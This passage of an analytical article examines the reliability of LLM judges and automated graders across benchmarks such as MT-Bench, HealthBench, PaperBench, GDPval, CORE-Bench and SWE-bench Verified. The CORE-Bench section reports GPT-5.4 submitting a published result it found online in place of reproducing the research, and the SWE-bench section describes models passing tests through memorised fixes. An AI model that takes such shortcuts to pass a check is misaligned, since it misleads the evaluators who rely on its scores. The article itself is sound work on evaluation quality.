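| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The best judges are nearly free of this bias, but a newer or more expensive model isn't necessarily less biased. GPT-5.4, the most accurate judge on MathArena's panel, was among the more biased here, though Norman and colleagues had switched off its reasoning to make the judges comparable, which may have worsened its result. A low average bias can also hide very unstable verdicts. Kimi K2.5 had almost no bias on average because its errors in the two directions cancelled out, yet swapping the answers changed about one verdict in ten.

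Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time, whatever the quality of the answers. When Qwen 3 8B saw the same pair in the same order several times, its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, the highest in the study, but it also had the largest position bias.

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has become very small. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They warn that this result covers only one prompt and one way of measuring. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B also scored close to zero, although both came out within weeks of the AlpacaEval study, in which another GPT-4 model's verdicts shifted dramatically with length. Either the bias disappeared within weeks or this measure is less sensitive than asking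 models for longer answers. The correlation also doesn't control for quality. If longer answers tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a judge with a correlation of zero might be penalising length. In a July 2026 study of correlated errors, Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges had less position and length bias but still had some.

The judges' agreement with the human experts looks impressive as a raw percentage but mediocre when measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the expert verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Across the 21 judges, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51.

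Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), but at that level, raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie.

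Suppose that experts call a fifth of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, and that a judge never declares a tie but matches 85% of the other verdicts. Its headline agreement, which excludes ties, is 85%. Over all pairs it agrees only 68% of the time, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.47, which is close to what the real judges scored. Judges of this kind can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, but they may pick a winner where people see no difference, and length or position can decide those cases.

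MT-Bench also fails to show large differences between judges. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so good results on conversational answers are weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that their data couldn't show whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

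One way to test for self-preference is to compare a judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. In the AlpacaEval study, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, about 13 points higher than the 32.7% it received from GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Most of that gap could be a general reluctance to favour the baseline, because Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 28.9%, compared with 19.3% from GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large still ranked itself below both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) extends this approach by using three other models as "gold" judges of each answer's quality, so its result depends on those judges being right.

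*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

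Each model then judged its own answer against an equally good one, in both orders. The researchers counted a vote for itself only if the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, the same model judged pairs of equally good answers by others. The researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the model chose it both times. The self-preference score is the rate at which the model chose its own answer minus the baseline rate.

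| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Being good at judging didn't prevent bias. Of the 13 models that picked the better answer in at least 80% of very unequal pairs, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four favoured others' by more than 8 points.

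Two LLM judges determined which answers were "equal" in quality, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.66). Three human experts independently grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automated ones on 79.8% of pairs. That is fairly good, because the researchers had chosen difficult cases, but a model may still prefer its own answer because it really is better.

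A bigger problem is that the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preference for length or style, which Yang and colleagues intended it to do. If the target is an arbitrary member of each pair, a judge that always picks the longer answer, regardless of who wrote it, will choose the target about 50% of the time. If that judge also writes the longest answers, it will choose its own 100% of the time, and the method will report a self-preference of 50 points. LongCat may choose its own answers because they are written in the style it favors in any answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may write more plainly than the style it favors. Controlling for length, as AlpacaEval does, would help separate self-preference from a general preference for longer answers.

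Some of the negative scores also rest on few usable verdicts. Four of the nine models that favoured others chose the target less than 11% of the time, which implies that they gave the same verdict in both orders for at most about a fifth of the pairs, and that position decided most of their choices. This doesn't apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the most consistent models.

Reporting on the study, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) gives a common explanation for self-preference. A judge scores text partly by how predictable the wording is to it, and a model's own writing is highly predictable to it. This alone would make every model favour its own work, so it can't explain the nine that did the opposite. The article also describes preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model that has learned from its outputs or comes from the same family. This could produce a tilt like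 o4-mini's towards other OpenAI models on the USAMO proofs, and forbidding models to grade themselves wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose the better answer on each of the five criteria separately, then taking a majority vote. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four models with strong self-preference. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before deciding sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

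### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published guidance on checking LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarised for the trade publication IT Brief. Google warns of the biases described above and recommends three checks:

- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance.
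- Use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by having at least two different models assess the same output.

Qwen 3 8B would have done best on the first check of all the judges in Norman and colleagues' study, despite its position bias. The researchers recommend also swapping the order of the answers, and checking for position bias specifically when a judge looks very repeatable. Giving each criterion to a separate judge resembles the method that reduced self-preference, and should make it harder for attractive formatting to raise the accuracy mark. Adding a second model helps only where its biases differ from the first model's.

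Comparison with human experts is the most informative of the three if the experts check the content rather than just voting, as Arena's visitors do. Even then, a single kappa for the whole sample wouldn't show a length bias. An evaluator would also have to measure the judge's agreement with the experts separately on pairs where the better answer is shorter.

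## Three graders that OpenAI tested against experts

In 2025 OpenAI released three benchmarks with answers that need specialist grading: HealthBench for medical advice, PaperBench for replicating AI research, and GDPval for professional work. It compared an automated grader with people on each benchmark. The comparisons used different measures, so their results (0.709, 0.83 and 66%) can't be compared directly. They also used answers from models of 2025 or earlier, but evaluators were still running HealthBench and GDPval on much stronger models in late 2026.

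### HealthBench: what the physicians checked

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the tested model writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, one at a time. Each criterion is worth a number of points, negative if it describes something a reply should not do. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points.

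Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3, 2 and −4 points, and a reply meets all but the second. It earns 3 of 10 possible points, or 30%. If the grader overlooks the fault worth −4, that one error raises the score to 70%. Such errors matter less in an average over 5,000 replies if some raise scores and others lower them.

OpenAI tested the grader by having physicians give their own verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of a conversation, a reply and a criterion, and two physicians judged most cases. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

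OpenAI measured GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians by macro F1. This starts with a separate F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + only the grader + only the physician),

where "both" counts the cases in which grader and physician gave that verdict, and the other terms count the cases in which only one of them did. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, gives the reason for it: both verdicts count equally, even if one is much rarer. The table shows how this works for four imaginary graders and 100 criteria, of which a physician marked 77 as met.

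| Grader | Both say met | Only grader says met | Only physician says met | Both say not met | Agreement | Macro F1 | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 77 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 77% | 0.44 | +23 |
| A second physician | 66 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 78% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Lenient grader | 72 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.71 | +8 |
| Strict grader | 58 | 5 | 19 | 18 | 76% | 0.71 | −14 |

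The second row uses roughly the rate at which the real physicians disagreed. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709, so it agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would, as OpenAI also concluded. But the last two rows have the same macro F1 as GPT-4.1, even though their scores are 22 points apart. Like kappa, macro F1 doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The physicians' disagreements would therefore largely cancel out over many cases, but a consistent bias in GPT-4.1's verdicts would not.

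Some of the physicians' disagreement might also be avoidable. When a conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high as in conversations without these problems. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would help only a little.

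A bigger limitation is that the physicians' verdicts cover just 34 of the 48,562 criteria. These 34 are general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as seeking context, expressing uncertainty or referring emergencies. They may well be harder to judge than a specific criterion, such as whether the reply mentions a particular drug. GPT-4.1 could therefore be more accurate on the full benchmark than 0.709 suggests, but the comparison doesn't show that it is.

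A later result is slightly less favourable to model graders. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested graders on 52 English cases for which OpenAI had published physicians' verdicts. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.728. The sample is small, but it suggests that parity with physicians depends on the grader and the cases. *JHealthBench-L* also reports a second grader's ranking of any model that shares a developer with the main grader. HealthBench originally had a more direct conflict, since GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the tested models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 had outscored physicians.

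### HealthBench in 2026: adjusted for length

In May 2026 OpenAI began to adjust its HealthBench scores for length. A longer reply has more chances to meet criteria that earn points, even if the extra text makes it less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the adjustment, which amounts to

adjusted score = raw score − *b* × (average length − 2,000) / 500,

with length in characters. The value of *b* is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations with clinicians. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI estimated *b* by running several of its models at different verbosity settings.

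| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Average length | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 49.6 | 2,208 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 2,973 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 50.6 | 2,145 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 2,872 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 | 1,724 | 33.8 | 32.9 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 1,922 | 40.7 | 38.4 | 2,775 |

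GPT-5.2 had the highest raw HealthBench score of the four models, and GPT-5.3 had clearly the lowest. The adjustment put GPT-5.5 first and eliminated GPT-5.1's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.3.

Varying a model's verbosity measures the effect of length better than comparing models that happen to write at different lengths, as AlpacaEval's regression does, but it still can't separate padding from useful additions. The adjustment also assumes that other developers' models gain as much from extra text as OpenAI's do. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models from many developers, applies OpenAI's values of *b* to all of them in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

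None of this tests the grader, because even a perfectly accurate grader would give more points to a long reply that meets more criteria. The adjustment therefore corrects a weakness in the rubrics. It also has almost no effect on HealthBench Consensus, the version of the benchmark built from the criteria that the physicians checked. There, *b* is only 0.20, probably because models already score around 95 and have little left to gain. Length matters far more on the full benchmark, where the physicians didn't check most of the criteria.

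Newer models don't always write longer HealthBench replies. LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page that collects published scores, lists a preview of GPT-5.6 whose replies average 1,764 characters, shorter than those of three of the four models above. The preview's raw score of 55.6 comes to 57.0 after adjustment.

Better replies may matter more than longer ones, because lenient grading shrinks the gaps between models, as it did on USAMO 2026. The lenient grader in the first table reported 85% for a model that met 77% of the criteria. With the same error rates, it would report 89.8% for a model that met 90%, so a real improvement of 13 percentage points would appear as less than 5. A strict grader would distort the comparison differently, so OpenAI's 2025 result isn't enough to determine how well the benchmark measures progress.

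Artificial Analysis follows OpenAI in using GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort to grade HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, but the 0.709 figure is for GPT-4.1, and neither the system card nor Artificial Analysis' methodology gives one for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes physicians comparing model replies with replies written by other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. These comparisons evaluate the replies, and OpenAI could use them to check whether HealthBench ranks models as physicians do.

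A new check against experts does not need a large sample. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked 159 replies from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a fourth settled disagreements. The researchers also compared each physician with the other two to see how well a physician does on the same kind of test. They accepted the grader if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too lenient for small studies, because having fewer replies widens the interval and makes it easier for the grader to pass.

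### PaperBench: from thousands of verdicts to one score

A PaperBench submission is much harder to mark than a medical reply, and can take an expert tens of hours. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a model receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and has to write code from scratch to reproduce the paper's experiments, without consulting the original code.

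To make grading manageable, the researchers worked with an author of each paper to break the replication into a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the end points, or leaves, are specific requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. There are 8,316 leaves, of three types:

- Code Development asks whether the code appears to implement something correctly.
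- Execution asks whether a particular step ran.
- Result Match asks whether the output reproduces a finding.

After the model finishes, the evaluators run its code on a fresh machine, so it can't get credit for results typed in by hand. An LLM judge then passes or fails each leaf. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the final score. A leaf's share of the final score is its weight as a fraction of the total weight of itself and its siblings, multiplied by the same fraction for every branch above it.

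Suppose the top of a tree has two branches, "methods" with a weight of 3 and "results" with a weight of 1. If "methods" has two equal leaves, each is worth 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5% of the score. If "results" has four equal leaves, each is worth 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%. A judge that gets one leaf wrong could change the score by either amount. Among the real trees, one paper's has 1,963 leaves and another's has 69. Both papers count equally in the benchmark average, so a typical error on one leaf of the smaller tree changes that average about 28 times as much.

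### JudgeEval: the judge was weakest on code

To choose a judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers. They wrote some from scratch, made others by modifying the original authors' code, and graded every leaf by hand. They then compared several models' grades with their own.

| Judge | Cost per paper | Overall F1 | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
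|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini as the grader, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. It estimated that hiring an expert to grade would cost about $1,200 per paper.

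The judge was less accurate on the leaves that mattered most than its overall figure of 0.83 suggests. It was good at comparing results with the paper but much worse at deciding whether code was correct without running it. The code leaves mattered most because the models of early 2025 earned nearly all their points on them. The best of these models in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, drops Execution and Result Match, so its scores depend entirely on the kind of grading the judge does worst.

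Starace and colleagues report mainly how well the judge scored individual leaves. They compare its score for a whole submission with a human grade in only one case, too few to estimate its bias. They also treat the human grades as perfect, though some of the judge's "errors" could be human mistakes. HealthBench and GDPval report how much experts agree with each other, which gives the grader a realistic target, but JudgeEval has no such figure.

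The judge must have made fewer errors on the weakest submissions than on those in JudgeEval. When Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini attempted the papers, each scored only about 5% on Code Development. If the judge had wrongly accepted even 10% of their failed code requirements, those scores would have been close to 10% or higher. Deciding whether plausible code is correct is harder than noticing that code is missing, and JudgeEval contains much more plausible code.

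For this reason, JudgeEval may describe the judge's accuracy on a 2026 model's work better than its accuracy on the work of the models that Starace and colleagues tested. Stronger models write fuller submissions, like those the researchers made for JudgeEval. They should also get more of their code to run, so more of their score would depend on Execution and Result Match, where the judge did better.

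When a submission is too long for PaperBench's judge to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. As models produce larger projects, the judge could wrongly fail a requirement because the code that meets it is in a file the judge didn't read. Starace and colleagues also did not test submissions designed to fool the judge, which they list as future work. An evaluator using PaperBench today has good reason to add some recent model submissions to JudgeEval, and to replace o3-mini if a newer judge does better on them.

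### GDPval: 66% agreement, and what it leaves out

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks for *GDPval*, such as writing a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet, from professionals in 44 occupations. An expert takes about seven hours on average to complete one, and there is often no list of correct features to check the work against. For each of the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by a model and a human professional.

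The comparison wasn't completely blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work or called it a tie 47.6% of the time, the highest rate of the seven models.

Expert grading is expensive. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The first time an expert graded a task, it took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the occupation's median wage. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000, though experts probably work faster on tasks they have seen before.

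OpenAI therefore also trained an experimental grader, built on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure its agreement with the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one sample is

1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|,

so the same choice counts as 1, opposite choices as 0, and a tie against a win as 0.5. The grader's average agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

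Neither figure accounts for chance agreement, so the five-point gap can seem smaller than it is. Suppose the experts and the grader each preferred the model's work 35% of the time and never declared ties. They would agree on 54.5% of comparisons even if their choices were unrelated. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.25 between the grader and an expert and 0.36 between two experts, so the grader would achieve only about two thirds of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

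Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered verdicts, and their formula already calculates the observed agreement used in its linear version. They only needed to correct for the agreement expected by chance.

The correction matters because a crude rule of always choosing the human's work does well on this measure. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work in only 12.5% of comparisons, so the rule would have agreed with them nearly 90% of the time. Across OpenAI's four tested models, it would have reached about 71%, a few points more or less depending on ties. The grader's 65.7% also covers three models from other developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, on which the rule would have done much worse, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the comparison shows that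 66% agreement is weak evidence that a grader can recognise good professional work.

It also partly explains why both the grader and the experts agreed most on the less capable models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, the comparisons get closer, so the 2025 average is likely to overstate how often a grader will agree with an expert. People find close comparisons hard too. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5 instead.

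The grader also agreed less closely with experts on OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, which is plausible for a grader built on GPT-5, but lower agreement alone doesn't show whether it scored those models too high or too low. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't reliably mark them. Some required internet access or programming languages other than Python, and others involved sounds the grader couldn't interpret. OpenAI used expert grades for its main results and says the grader is not a full substitute for them.

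### GDPval-AA: models judging models

GDPval-AA, which developers cite in their 2026 system cards, uses an LLM judge instead of experts. Artificial Analysis gives models the same 220 public tasks, with web access and software tools, and asks the judge to choose between two models' work. It converts the results into Elo ratings, which predict win rates as Chatbot Arena's scores do.

The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports early ratings of 1428 for GPT-5.2 and 1399 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's work about 54% of the time. A slight preference for one model's style could produce such a lead. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis tested the judge for self-preference, but that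 test wouldn't reveal a preference between models from two other developers.

Version 2.1, in use in November 2026, has three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis calls them a panel, but only one of them marks each comparison. Each judge marks about a third of the comparisons, and its preferences go into the ratings without being combined with the other judges'. On MathArena's panel, by contrast, a strict judge could overrule two lenient ones. Gemini marks all tasks with audio or video.

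Using judges from three developers reduces self-preference but still favors those developers' models. Suppose each judge raises the chance that its own developer's model wins an even contest from 50% to 60%. When an OpenAI model meets an Anthropic model, the two effects cancel out. When it meets an equally good model from DeepSeek, which has no judge on the panel, it wins 60% of the time with the OpenAI judge and 50% with the other two. Its overall win rate is 53.3%, an advantage of about 23 Elo points.

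Artificial Analysis also allows for differences in the judges' reliability, using a method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, the chance that a judge prefers submission A is

*q* × *P* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the chance that A wins according to the two models' ratings, and *q* is the judge's quality. A judge with a *q* of 1 follows the ratings and one with a *q* of 0.5 guesses. But Artificial Analysis estimates *q* from past GDPval-AA judgments, all made by models. If the judges share a liking for polished slides, the one that follows it most consistently may get the highest *q*. Only expert verdicts could show that the preference was mistaken.

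The published methodology for GDPval-AA describes no comparison with expert verdicts. OpenAI's 65.7% figure can't substitute for one, because it comes from a different grader, which compared models with people. GDPval-AA compares models with each other and, after an initial round, deliberately pairs models with similar ratings. This uses the judges efficiently but gives them many of the hardest decisions. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names and randomises the order of the two submissions. It describes no adjustment for length in GDPval-AA, although it uses one for HealthBench. Its published confidence intervals for the ratings don't account for a preference that all three judges share.

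The missing comparison matters most for claims about human professionals. When version 2 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the scale so that work by human experts rated about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru. LLM judges had therefore rated any model above 1000 as better than the professionals. If those judges preferred model-written work to equally good human work, every model would have looked better against people, but the ranking of the models could have stayed the same. Version 2.1 instead fixes the scale by setting one DeepSeek model at 1600.

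OpenAI's experts have graded thousands of pieces of work on these 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis could run its three judges on those comparisons and report how often they prefer the human professional's work when the experts did. That would directly measure the judges' leaning towards model-written work, though only for models from 2025. For current models, experts would need to judge new pairs, including some of the close ones that decide the ranking.

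## Automated checks of code and research reproduction

An answer's length and polish don't affect a program that compares numbers or runs tests, but someone has to decide in advance what the program will accept. It will reject any valid answer they didn't anticipate and won't check any requirement they left out.

### CORE-Bench: better grading or a better setup?

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research. Unlike PaperBench, it gives them the original code and data, and a program grades their answers. In its hardest version, an agent has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the output. There are 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

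In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, then told the benchmark's developers that the model did much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, than in their standard setup, CORE-Agent. He had also found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. The developers spent three days checking these results. Kapoor (2025) reports the scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

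| Setup | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42% | not reported |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% |

Moving to Claude Code added 36 points, and correcting the grading added another 17. Anthropic gives only the total change, from 42% to 95%, and describes the grading faults in more detail than the new setup, so a reader could easily attribute all 53 points to the corrected grading. The 17-point gain applies only to Claude Code. Regrading might have added less to the CORE-Agent score, because an agent that never gets the code running produces no correct answer for the grader to reject.

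Anthropic's example of a grading fault is an answer of 96.12, which lost credit because the grader expected 96.124991…. The cause was probably the way the developers had set the tolerance. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, give the formula as

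mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of runs, *s* is the standard deviation of their results, and *t* is about 4.3 for three runs. If the runs gave 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the interval would be 95.7 to 96.7, and 96.12 would pass. But if all three gave 96.124991, *s* would be zero, the interval would shrink to a single point, and 96.12 would fail. The grader was therefore strictest about the results that were easiest to reproduce.

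Kapoor's team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. They dropped a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. The faults had been much harder to notice when the developers built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

This kind of regrading can only raise a score, because it checks only the outputs marked as failures. Finding over-credit requires checking the successes too. Regrading also favours the model whose failures were reviewed, and here the reviewer worked for that model's developer.

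### Correct answers without the research

In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues audited 45 tasks that ask agents to reproduce research. They used language models to flag suspicious steps in agents' transcripts, then read every flagged run and every failed run themselves. Fifteen tasks contained errors, such as an answer key that gave the lowest value on a chart when the question asked for the highest. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the research. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 were affected in total.

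One question asked for the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. Another required only counting certain rows in a data file that came with the paper. The grader compares final answers, so it gives these shortcuts the same credit as a full reproduction.

The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten new ones to make a 39-task version, v1.1. Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% on it in Claude Code, and the best agent scored 100%, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. But Opus 4.5 also scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent, a difference of three tasks, so Claude Code's advantage fell from 36 points to 7.6. Faulty tasks may have caused some of the original gap, though the comparison isn't clean, because the tasks had changed and Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning only in Claude Code. The setup clearly matters for other models,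 such as GPT-5.4, which scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex.

The new version also has weaknesses. When GPT-5.4 couldn't find the data for one task, it searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted that. It failed only because it copied the number from the wrong experiment. With the right number, it would have received full credit without reproducing the result.

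The new grading rules may still reject the answer of 96.12. They allow a numerical difference of only about 0.001 for a value this size, and 96.12 is 0.005 away from the expected value. They also accept an unrounded answer when the key is rounded, but here the answer is rounded and the key is not.

### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, has a similar problem because the developers who fixed each bug wrote the tests to check their own solution, not every possible one. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. Another team then rechecked every issue the engineers flagged.

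The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). Of those, 49 had tests that required particular implementation details, 26 had tests for features missing from the description, and 7 had other faults.

In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code ignored type hints, which programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The bug report doesn't mention this name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

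Another problem describes a bug where a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution zero. The original fix also corrected two other bugs, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the others.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI suspected that the solutions were in the model's training data. On one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

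An over-strict test can therefore cause both kinds of error, by rejecting correct code from a model that was not trained on the original fix and accepting code from a model that has memorized it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too. The best model passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so by that estimate at least a tenth of the tasks are broken ones that it passes. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little and let incomplete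 solutions through.

A wrong threshold can reverse a ranking. Anthropic reports that some tasks in a benchmark by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the target.

### What METR's reviewers found in passing code

OpenAI's first audit covered problems that a model often failed, so it was suited to finding correct solutions that had been marked wrong. METR studied code that had passed its tests, which is where undeserved passes would show up.

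For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs, not counting runs where it had found the human solution online. METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and judged that all 15, including the four that had passed the tests, needed substantial extra work before the project could merge the code into its official version.

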